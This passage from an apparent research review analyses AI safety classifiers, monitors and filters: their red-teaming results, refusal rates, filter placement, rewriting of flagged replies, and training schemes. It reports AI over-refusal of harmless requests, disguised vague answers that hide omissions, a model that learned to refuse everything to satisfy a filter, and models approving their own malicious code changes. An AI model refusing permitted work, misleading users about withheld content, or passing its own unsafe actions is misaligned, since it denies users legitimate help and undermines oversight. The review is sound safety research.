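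The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same data on which they compared the pairs, which would normally make the results look too good. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights did nearly as well. A more important limitation is that the combination applies only to escalated exchanges. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a very low score, the exchange is not escalated and the larger classifier cannot correct the error.

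#### What the red teaming found

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack produced answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this system as the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is more robust than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade. Even against the 2025 design, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the three newer systems, taken together, are more robust than the 2025 design. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design, and a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

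The final system also refused more queries than its two predecessors. The refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, or about 140 more refusals per million queries, but screening took an eighth as much compute. That may be a worthwhile trade for a company that handles enormous amounts of traffic.

### How far 0.38% can be compared with 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues compare their flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the apparent drop of about 87% may not reflect a real fall in refusals.

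| | 0.38% (2025) | 0.05% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Increase in refusals after adding classifiers | Share of all queries that the system flagged |
| Restricted topic | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Sample | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Answering model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The 2025 figure is also based on only about 19 additional refusals, so its margin of error is roughly plus or minus 0.17 percentage points.

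The newer system also has a disadvantage in this comparison, because it restricts four kinds of weapons instead of one and so has more opportunities to make mistakes. The improvement looks much larger against the 2025 system with a comparable range of topics, which refused 1.74% of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the 2025 design, which is the fairest baseline in the 2026 paper. The final system's rate is about a third lower, so most of the drop from 0.38% or 1.74% came before the team introduced exchange screening, cascades or probes.

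Stricter limits on false alarms probably explain part of the earlier fall. The 2025 study allowed false alarms on up to 5% of single-turn WildChat conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues set their version of the same design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Changes in the training data and in what people asked may also have contributed, but the published figures do not separate these causes.

Even the comparison with 0.073% is approximate, because the systems guarded different models at different times. According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week of each system's deployment, but according to the main text, the 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow deployment. A change in traffic could easily account for a difference of two or three refusals per 10,000 queries.

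The 2026 paper gives no new false-alarm rate for GPQA or for conversations about chemistry. The team found that the probe alone did worse than the larger classifier on harmless scientific requests, but gave no corresponding rate for the combined system. The overall rate could therefore have fallen while chemists still faced many more refusals than other users.

Anthropic designed the systems, chose the questions, set the grading rules and reported the results. Some outsiders have also tested the systems. Sharma and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute for attacking prototypes, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the same institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither paper reports what the government testers found, so their involvement does not independently confirm the published rates.

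### OpenAI's two-tier monitors for biology

OpenAI gives test results for its biology cascade in the GPT-5 system card, a safety document released with the model in 2025. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a reasoning model then reviews it. The system checks users' messages, calls to external tools and the final reply.

The main difference from Anthropic's cascade is that OpenAI's first stage screens for topic rather than signs of harm. An ordinary biology question may never reach Anthropic's larger classifier, while OpenAI's topic classifier should escalate a schoolchild's question about cells as readily as one about a dangerous virus. Recognising biology is easier than recognising danger, but OpenAI's slower second model has more harmless material to examine as a result. That model's output alone determines the final decision, whereas Anthropic's system combines the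 scores of both stages.

OpenAI published these results for the two monitors:

| Monitor | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate restricted content from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The system blocks a harmful exchange only if both monitors flag it. If these rates applied to the same exchanges and the errors were independent, the two monitors together would catch about 80% of harmful exchanges. But OpenAI deliberately made the reasoning monitor's test difficult by including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so recall on more typical harmful requests is probably higher.

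The reasoning monitor's precision was 64.7%, so about 35% of its flags in this test were mistaken. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless examples it flagged, depends on how much of the test was harmful, which OpenAI does not state. The rate would be about 46% if half of the examples were harmful and about 5% if a tenth were. Neither figure is comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, which is for ordinary traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall over precision and that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses.

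Other refusals result from OpenAI's policy and would occur even if the monitors made no mistakes. The policy restricts detailed help with modifying or propagating biological agents, even for beneficial purposes such as vaccines. OpenAI was preparing a programme that would give vetted life-science customers such detailed answers but still block help with weapons.

OpenAI's red-teaming results look better than the monitor's 83.8% recall suggests. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields, who spent about 380 hours red teaming and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained practically useful information for developing weapons and that the monitor would have blocked all three. Participants in red teaming organised by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and reported 277 successful jailbreaks. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor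 would have blocked 58. The other two were grading errors.

FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking the system. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible route past the monitors, but that route substantially reduced the quality of the answers. It found no attack that got past every layer and still produced high-quality output. This account is more informative than the acknowledgements in Anthropic's papers because it includes an overall finding, although OpenAI was again the publisher.

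The recall figures are older than the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI measured them for ChatGPT agent, the first launch it treated as having high biological and chemical capability. It did not repeat the tests for GPT-5 because the monitors were the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's overall safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure the answering model without the production classifiers, so their high refusal rates are not evidence that the monitors' recall has improved.

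## Where to screen and what to do with a flagged answer

Anthropic and OpenAI screen both requests and replies, so their results don't show what each check contributes. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire tested one filter on the same conversations, applying it to the request only, the reply only, and both. They also tested a system in which a second model rewrites flagged replies.

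### Comparing three placements

The study scores each system by what the user finally sees. Usefulness is the share of turns in which the user sees a harmless, relevant reply, and Harmful Exposure is the share in which the user sees a harmful one. A blocked turn counts towards neither.

For the main test, trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to severe. GPT-4 answered 289 and GPT-5.1 the other 961. Annotators rated every prompt and reply as Safe, Low, Medium or High, and Medium and High counted as harmful. The filter, Azure AI Content Safety, blocked whatever it rated Medium or above.

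The second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, with replies from GPT-5. It used a different filter, a version of the language model T5 trained on ToxicChat, and language models instead of people judged the results.

| Screening | Usefulness, main test | Harmful Exposure, main test | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful Exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
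| Input only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Input and response | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |

In both tests, response screening preserved more useful replies than the other options but also let more harmful ones through. About half of the ToxicChat prompts came from the T5 filter's own training data, but the options ranked the same when the team left those prompts out.

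### Why input screening blocks so many good replies

The filter judged prompts fairly well, flagging 94% of the 618 harmful prompts in the main test and 6.5% of the 632 harmless ones. But only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts led to a harmful reply.

Even a filter that judged every prompt correctly would therefore have withheld 581 harmless replies to stop 37 harmful ones. It would also have missed nine harmful replies to harmless prompts. One of those prompts stated that the thumbscrew was an instrument of torture first used in early modern Europe. GPT-4 replied by describing how the device crushed fingers, and the annotators rated the reply Medium for violence. A filter that judged every reply correctly would have blocked only the 46 harmful replies.

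The response filter stopped only 16 of the 46 harmful replies and blocked 104 harmless ones. Input screening, which checks only the requests, prevented 30 harmful replies. When the team raised the threshold to High, the response filter blocked about 22 replies, but the published rates imply that it caught none of the seven that annotators had rated High.

One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues used the same filter in every position. They note that both of their filters suit short text that resembles a prompt, but replies in the main test averaged 205 words, compared with 19 for prompts. A filter built for long replies might reduce exposure without the losses of input screening, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

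#### What the gap in usefulness means for ordinary users

Compared with input screening, response screening gave users 473 more useful replies and 14 more harmful ones, or about 34 useful replies for each additional harmful one. The trade is probably less favorable than this ratio makes it look, because the measure counts a refusal as useful if it addresses what the person asked. Most of the turns that input screening blocked began with a harmful prompt, and many of those users would presumably have got a well-worded refusal instead of a standard block message.

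The difference is much smaller for harmless prompts. Input screening blocked 41 of the 632 harmless prompts, response screening blocked 26, and the two together blocked 65. Response screening therefore blocked 15 fewer harmless prompts than input screening but let through 14 more harmful replies. Someone who cares mainly about false alarms has much less reason to prefer response screening than the usefulness scores suggest.

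Adding response screening to input screening stopped four more harmful replies and blocked 24 more harmless prompts. Both checks blocked only two of the same harmless prompts, so the number of false alarms with both in use was nearly the sum of their separate totals. The harmful replies they stopped overlapped much more.

### Choosing a placement from a limit on harm

Hu and colleagues suggest that a provider first decide how much harmful exposure it will accept, then choose the most useful screening placement within that limit.

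| Most useful placement | Ceiling in the main test | Ceiling on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Response only | 2.40% or more | 0.62% or more |
| Input only | From 1.28% to just under 2.40% | From 0.28% to just under 0.62% |
| Input and response | From 0.96% to just under 1.28% | From 0.19% to just under 0.28% |
| None of the three | Under 0.96% | Under 0.19% |

With a ceiling of 2% in the main test, for example, the provider would have to screen inputs and accept a usefulness of 47.84%.

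The boundaries are approximate. Response screening let through 30 harmful replies in 1,250 turns (2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.69% to 3.41%), so a provider with a ceiling of 2.5% couldn't be sure of staying within it. The boundary between input screening and screening both sides depends on only four replies.

A provider could also keep the filter on the reply and lower its threshold. That might meet the 2% ceiling and still preserve far more useful replies than input screening does. The study doesn't test this option, because whenever the team changed the filter's threshold, they changed the definition of harm to match. The table therefore compares only one point from each of three curves.

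#### Ordinary traffic

About half of the prompts in the main test were harmful, so its rates are a poor guide to those of a normal service. To check the pattern on ordinary traffic, the team replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of production and compared screening both prompts and responses with screening responses alone.

Dropping the input check reduced the share of turns blocked from 0.1489% to 0.1143%. Blocks of harmless prompts fell from 0.1183% to 0.0931% of turns, or from about 178 to 140. The share of displayed replies that were harmful rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, or from about 118 to 120.

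In this traffic, dropping the input check and screening only responses prevented about 38 wrongful refusals of harmless prompts but let through two more harmful replies. In the main test, the same change prevented 39 wrongful refusals and let through 18 more harmful replies. The case for dropping the input check therefore looks much stronger on ordinary traffic, but the evidence is weaker because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations. Automatic graders supplied all the labels, and grading errors could easily account for a difference of two replies.

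Both benchmarks consist of single prompts, and the main one is entirely in English. Longer conversations and other languages could change the ranking. Response screening has to either hold text back or withdraw it after the user has seen it, and it comes too late if an agent has already acted.

### Rewriting a flagged reply

A filter that can only block will always lose some useful replies. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a response filter that gives a flagged reply a second chance:

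1. The filter flags the reply.
2. Probes classify the request by subject and decide whether the system should rewrite the reply or write a refusal that refers to the request.
3. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, writes the new text.
4. The same filter checks it. The user sees the text if it passes and a block message if it fails, with no second attempt.

In the main test, this reduced blocks from 120 turns (9.60%) to three (0.24%). Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%, slightly above the 94.00% without a filter, because a rewrite can turn a harmful reply into a useful one. On ToxicChat, blocks fell from 4.07% to 0.50% and usefulness rose from 92.55% to 95.99%.

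Rewriting flagged replies makes flags less disruptive for users, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmful replies the filter misses. In the main test, annotators judged all 117 rewritten replies that users would have seen to be safe and relevant, though with a sample of this size, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as about 2.5%. Users would still have seen the same 30 harmful replies as before, because the filter never flagged them for rewriting.

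#### How much of the gain is real

Of the 120 replies that the filter flagged, 104 were already harmless and useful, so most of the improvement came from repairing the filter's false alarms. A more accurate filter would have let through the original replies, which were usually longer and more specific.

The system also wrote a refusal for 83 of the 120, so at least 80 of the 117 "useful" new texts were refusals. One prompt claimed that Hindus are less successful because they are less intelligent. The original reply rejected the claim and explained the role of education, discrimination and economic opportunity. The system replaced it with a short text that cited a policy against harmful stereotypes and suggested looking at data on education and income. The study scores both replies as safe and relevant, although the original was clearly better.

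The team reviewed 109 examples by hand. Rewriting cut the average length from 382 words to 248 in the 37 that kept a substantive answer, and from 326 words to 61 in the 72 refusals. One person asked about dating apps for people interested in BDSM, and the original reply named several. The rewrite used the phrase "alternative lifestyles" and named no apps, but it kept advice on privacy and on meeting strangers safely, and was still counted as useful.

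This vagueness is a predictable result of how the team developed the rewriting instructions. In the public version of the system, software tried many wordings of the instructions and scored the results. Passing the filter made up 60% of the score, relevance 30% and a separate judgement of harmlessness 10%, with heavy penalties for clearly harmful text. This scoring favours vague rewrites because replacing a specific word with a general one is an easy way to pass a filter.

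A further test on ToxicChat shows that evasive answers can score well on usefulness. One version of the system had to rewrite every flagged reply and could not openly refuse. An automatic judge found that 46% of its rewrites in effect declined the request, compared with 21% for a version that could choose between rewriting and refusing. Yet the version that had to rewrite scored slightly higher, with 200 of 230 flagged replies counted as useful, compared with 194 for the other.

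#### Lost crisis information

The reviewers found cases in which the new text left out a hotline or other crisis resources that the original reply had given on a subject close to self-harm. They didn't record how many replies could have lost these resources, so we can't tell from the study how often this happens. Neither main measure detects the loss, since a reply without a hotline number can still be harmless and relevant.

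Other research suggests that this crisis information matters to people whom a chatbot turns away. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. They treat the referral to other help as a separate stage of a refusal, which can itself do good or harm. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so the ratings don't describe a typical refusal. A provider could reduce the risk by having ordinary software add the crisis information to every reply on self-harm, whatever the rewriting model produces.

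#### The added delay

Choosing what to do and writing the new text took an average of 0.47 seconds in the main system. Only 9.6% of turns needed this step, so the average over all turns was 0.045 seconds. When language models rather than probes made the choice, the step took 13.8 seconds, and with GPT-5 as the rewriter it took 17.7 to 32.7 seconds, depending on the version.

These times don't include generating the original reply or running the filter twice, so the user's full wait is longer. The system must also hold back the whole rewrite until the filter has checked it. A wait of a few seconds may be acceptable after a flag, but half a minute would feel like a failure to many people.

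### Fallback and human review

Hu and colleagues tested only blocking and rewriting. Fallback, which Anthropic uses with Claude Fable 5, makes the most sense for subjects such as weapons chemistry, where a weaker model may not know enough to give dangerous help. It makes less sense for hate, because a weak model can write an insult about as well as a strong one.

A provider can also hold a flagged reply until a person has reviewed it. A reviewer can weigh context that a filter misses, but the user has to wait, and a large service would need many reviewers. At the 0.1143% flag rate of response screening in the production replay, a service handling ten million turns a day would send reviewers about 11,400 cases a day. At two minutes each, those cases would take about 380 hours, or nearly 48 people working eight-hour shifts. About four in five of the cases would concern harmless prompts if the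 replay's labels are right.

Privacy rules like those that applied to the replay can also prevent human review. Human review is more practical where flags are rare and mistakes are serious, or for checking a sample of blocked answers afterwards to see whether the threshold is right. Hu and colleagues recommend human oversight alongside rewriting in high-stakes fields.

### How people react to refusals

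However the provider handles a flagged answer, some users will get less than they asked for. The wording of the reply they receive strongly affects how they judge the system.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings of replies. The participants put innocent-sounding questions to a chatbot, such as how to make fire without matches. For each question, the researchers gave them a motive. In one version, the person was preparing for a camping trip, and in the other, they might need to burn evidence of a crime. Each participant saw four full answers and one example of each of four kinds of refusal:

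- a flat refusal, which only declines
- an explained refusal, which gives a reason
- a redirection, which declines and offers related information
- a partial answer, which stays general and leaves out practical detail.

GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, follow from the study's regression results.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again | Transparency |
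|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 | 2.72 |

A partial answer reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave an explanation or an alternative also did better than a flat refusal, but people rated them much closer to a flat refusal than to an answer. This makes the usefulness figures for rewriting less convincing, because most of the texts that Hu and colleagues counted as recovered were refusals with an explanation or an alternative.

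The motives participants acted out made almost no difference to their ratings. They liked full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions, so a provider can't decide what to refuse from satisfaction alone. They were playing a role in a single exchange, and people who really need an answer may react more strongly.

#### The trouble with partial answers

Zheng and colleagues defined the partial answers in this experiment as deliberately vague replies that appear cooperative and contain no statement of refusal. Participants nonetheless rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. Some of the advantage of partial answers may therefore come from people not noticing that the chatbot had withheld something.

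That could be dangerous, because someone who asks which cleaning products not to mix and gets a vague reply about ventilation may believe they have the whole answer. A partial answer that says what it omits would avoid this, and providers can train the answering model to write one. It might score lower than the disguised version, but the experiment didn't test it.

Explaining a refusal can also mislead the user when the screening model has flagged the answer by mistake. Of the 72 rewritten refusals that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 39% contained the words "violates our policy". After a false alarm, those words are a false accusation. It would be more accurate to say that an automatic check stopped the reply and may have been mistaken.

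#### Refusals in real conversations

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) also compared styles of refusal. According to the summary in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people often found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 models to study what people did after a refusal, instead of asking how they felt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases to see whether the person wrote again after the first reply.

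In 7 of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of people who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. These results are adjusted for what people had asked, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. For the model Koala, the apparent loss was 21 points before the adjustment and 3 points after it.

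For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the rate at which users continued the conversation was 16.6 points lower after terse refusals and 9.6 points lower after long ones, which fits the experiments. But continuing is an imperfect sign of satisfaction. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. The logs also come from research sites with many enthusiasts and testers, and the comparisons include refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

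How much it helps to explain a refusal may depend on how often someone is refused. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with answers from a chatbot. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals either gave no reason or gave one, such as a lack of relevant information.

When people saw two refusals, giving the reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Every group that saw refusals was more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though people rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

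These refusals were about missing knowledge rather than safety, so the result may not fully apply to blocks by a screening model. If it does, explanations will help least where false alarms are most common. Four refusals in 18 questions is 22%, slightly below the false-alarm rate of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers on the GPQA chemistry questions. A chemist whose questions are blocked that often would benefit more from a screening model that makes fewer mistakes than from a better-worded message.

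## How screening combines with the answering model's own refusals

A better screening model removes only some wrongful refusals, because the answering model also refuses harmless requests. Suppose a driver who wants to protect her car asks how thieves steal cars without a key. The answering model may decline, since its training discourages it from helping with theft. If it answers, the screening model may still block the reply.

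### Two sets of mistakes

As with filters that run side by side, the total number of wrongful refusals depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Suppose the answering model wrongly refuses 4% of harmless requests and the screening model wrongly flags 3%. Suppose also that the answering model gives a harmful answer to 10% of harmful requests, and the screening model would miss 20%.

| Overlap between the two models' mistakes | Harmless requests refused, per 1,000 | Harmful answers released, per 100 harmful requests |
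|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 40 | 10 |
| What chance would produce | about 69 | 2 |
| None | 70 | 0 |

A provider would like the two models to wrongly refuse the same harmless requests but miss different harmful ones. It will rarely get both, because a screening model different enough to catch what the answering model misses will probably also block some of its good answers to harmless requests.

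The product can also become more cautious than anyone intended, because each model's team can meet its target for wrongful refusals, 4% for one and 3% for the other, while users have up to 7% of their harmless requests refused.

The total number of wrongly refused requests can be even higher than separate tests suggest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around older open models and set several of them to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. Results from each safeguard alone implied that the full stack would refuse 60% of the harmless prompts in their tests, but it refused 83%. One likely reason is that some of the safeguards alter the prompt, so a later one may react to text the user never wrote. Many of the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so the 83% figure doesn't show how often the stack would refuse ordinary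 requests. But the gap between the predicted and actual rates means that a provider has to test the whole system.

Extra refusals don't necessarily make a system safer. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of complying with harmful ones (−0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

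A provider can easily count which model produced each refusal, because a block replaces the answering model's reply with a fixed message. In one set of tests in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a screening model blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 harmful prompts, and the answering model refused another 34 to 44. The screening model therefore produced less than half of the refusals. In another comparison, one system refused all 100 harmful prompts, and its screening model had blocked 99 of them. A second system, with a different screening model, refused 91. Its screening model had blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the answering model.

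Counts of which model refused each prompt don't show how many refusals the screening model added, because the answering model might have declined many of the blocked prompts anyway. To measure the added refusals, a provider has to run the same prompts without the screening model.

### Training the answering model to suit the filter

Developers often train an answering model to produce fewer replies that the filter would block. Ball and Haupt argue that this can make the replies harder to filter correctly. Suppose the filter blocks any reply that scores 0.5 or more, and the answer about car theft scores 0.7. Training that rewards only passing the filter may teach the model to write an answer that scores 0.48. That answer may still contain the harmful detail in a form the filter misses, or it may be harmless but so close to the threshold that a small change in wording would get it blocked.

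The rule from the section on thresholds shows why such replies have the highest expected loss. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, the best threshold is a 10% chance of harm. The system releases a reply with a 1% chance of harm, for an expected loss of 0.09, and blocks one with a 90% chance, for an expected loss of 0.10. For a reply with exactly a 10% chance, the expected loss is 0.90 whether the system blocks it or releases it.

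Ball and Haupt prove a general version of this. If releasing a reply never becomes more valuable as its score rises, blocking it never becomes less valuable, and the threshold is the best one, then the system's value is lowest at the threshold. Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards the answering model for staying away from it:

$$R(x,y)=u(x,y)+|t(x,y)-0.5|$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ is the reply. The first term, $u$, is a usefulness score from a separate reward model, and $t$ is the filter's estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe. A reply with $t = 0.48$ gets 0.02 from the second term, and one with $t = 0.03$ gets 0.47. A plainly harmful reply with $t = 0.97$ also gets 0.47, on the reasoning that the filter will stop it.

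#### What changed in the tests

Ball and Haupt trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Gemma 2, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The 7,880 training prompts consisted of 4,000 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. They compared each model before and after training, with the filter in place both times. GPT-4.1 graded helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3, and every blocked reply automatically got the lowest score on both scales.

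| Answering model | Helpfulness, before → after | Harmfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 → 2.26 | 0.27 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 → 2.66 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 → 2.71 | 0.14 → 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every model. Helpfulness changed little, and only the gains for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma were statistically significant. On harmless prompts alone, helpfulness rose by 0.03 to 0.11 points in the three larger models and fell by 0.18 in the smallest. The evidence that harmful answers decreased is therefore stronger than the evidence that wrongful refusals did.

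Two variations show how easily such training goes wrong. In the first, Ball and Haupt removed the usefulness score and rewarded only distance from the threshold. The three larger models still did well, but the smallest began to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is probably the easiest kind of text for a filter to classify with confidence, so a model rewarded for the filter's confidence can score well by refusing.

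In the second variation, the reward also depended on the request. For unsafe requests, the answering model got a higher reward for more clearly unsafe replies, which the filter was supposed to catch. The filter blocked far more replies (305 instead of 33 for the largest model), but it didn't catch enough of the unsafe ones. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models and helpfulness fell in all four, so weakening the answering model's own refusals and relying on the filter made the results worse overall here.

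#### How far to trust the result

The finding on helpfulness depends on which model grades the replies. Ball and Haupt had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the version without the usefulness score. GPT-4.1's grades had shown slight gains in helpfulness for the three larger models, but Gemini's showed losses of 0.24 and 0.20 for two of them and a gain of 0.15 for the largest. Harmfulness fell under both graders. Each result comes from a single training run, with replies of at most 96 tokens.

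The experiments compare the trained models with the originals, not with models trained in the ordinary way to avoid the filter. They are therefore better evidence that the proposed training helps than that ordinary training causes the problem it is meant to fix. The threshold of 0.5 is best only if both kinds of error are equally bad and the filter's scores are true probabilities, and Llama Guard's scores often were not.

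Ball and Haupt also acknowledge that if the filter is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, the training could lead the answering model to produce more of it. They leave open what happens when a provider trains against one filter and later replaces it, although easy replacement is one of the main reasons for having a separate filter.

### Training the model to answer within limits

OpenAI also changed the answering model's training, but without using the filter's scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) criticizes training models either to comply or to refuse, because such models base the decision on how a request sounds. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks but flatly refused one that sought the same information in more suspicious wording.

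Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one reward model scores how helpful the response is ($h$) and another scores how well it complies with the safety policy ($s$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

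$$r = h\cdot s$$

In an invented scoring of replies to the question about car theft, step-by-step instructions might get $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for 0.1. An overview of common methods, with advice on preventing them, might get $h=0.7$ and $s=1$, for 0.7. Because the two scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation, and a safe but useless reply gets little reward.

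The request still matters somewhat. Both reward models receive it along with the answer, and the policy requires the model to refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

#### Results from OpenAI's tests

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new training but differed from o3 in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded the replies.

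In the controlled experiment, the new training made answers safer when the user's intention was unclear and kept safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose slightly on unclear and harmless prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on unclear prompts and ten on malicious ones.

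Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the controlled model's answers safe with the new training and 87% with the old. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and the rest were ties. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so their agreement with the automatic grader is reassuring.

The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

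The evidence of a benefit to people asking ordinary questions is weaker. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where the model offered cautions and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. That is an improvement, but it doesn't reduce false refusals. The gain on clearly harmless prompts was small, and the helpfulness averages cover only answers that the grader considered safe.

Safe-completion training strengthens the case for screening responses instead of requests, but the screen then has to distinguish a general account of car theft from usable instructions. Responses that go as far as the policy allows may well fall in the uncertain region that Ball and Haupt want models to avoid. Neither study tested the two approaches together.

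*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Predicting whether the answer will be harmful

A screening model can also account for the answering model's own caution. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) argue that input screens over-refuse because they ignore whether the answering model would have responded safely. Hu and colleagues found that most harmful prompts can get harmless replies. Li and Zhan's system, OutGuard, uses the answering model's internal states to predict whether its answer will be harmful. They built it for models that take images as well as text, and tested it on LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5.

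The training labels describe the answer. If the model refuses a harmful request or responds with a warning, the example counts as safe. Li and Zhan train one small classifier for each layer of the answering model, keep those that do well on separate validation data, and let them decide by majority vote. (The paper is inconsistent about timing. It promises a decision before the answer is complete, but its formal description uses the internal states for every token of the answer.)

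With LLaVA, OutGuard wrongly blocked 7.5% of safe cases and missed 5.5% of harmful ones on test questions similar to the training data. On unfamiliar data, the rate of wrongful blocks rose to 20.8%. With Qwen, it rose from 6.3% to 25.6%.

The results were much worse on XSTest's harmless questions that sound alarming, to which Li and Zhan added generated images. OutGuard had the lowest over-refusal rates, but they were still above 50%, at 58.4% with LLaVA and 63.2% with Qwen. The other guardrails ranged from 70.8% to 100% with LLaVA and from 77.6% to 100% with Qwen. One of these blocked a question about where to buy a can of coke, which OutGuard allowed.

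The training data may explain part of this. The 500 harmless examples in the main collection were ordinary questions about pictures, so the classifiers saw few harmless requests that sound dangerous. The benefit of predicting the answer also depends on how often the answering model responds safely to harmful requests. In that collection, it refused or gave a warning for 847 of 2,194 harmful inputs (39%). If the model responded safely more often, an input screen would block more safe answers, and OutGuard would have more of them to let through.

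### Self-review and separate review

A provider could also ask the answering model to check its own reply. This avoids training a second model, and the check can draw on at least as much knowledge of the subject as the reply did. But the check may miss the same problems the model missed when writing the reply.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions, mainly code changes and steps taken with software tools. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when they had just produced it in the same conversation than when the same action appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction.

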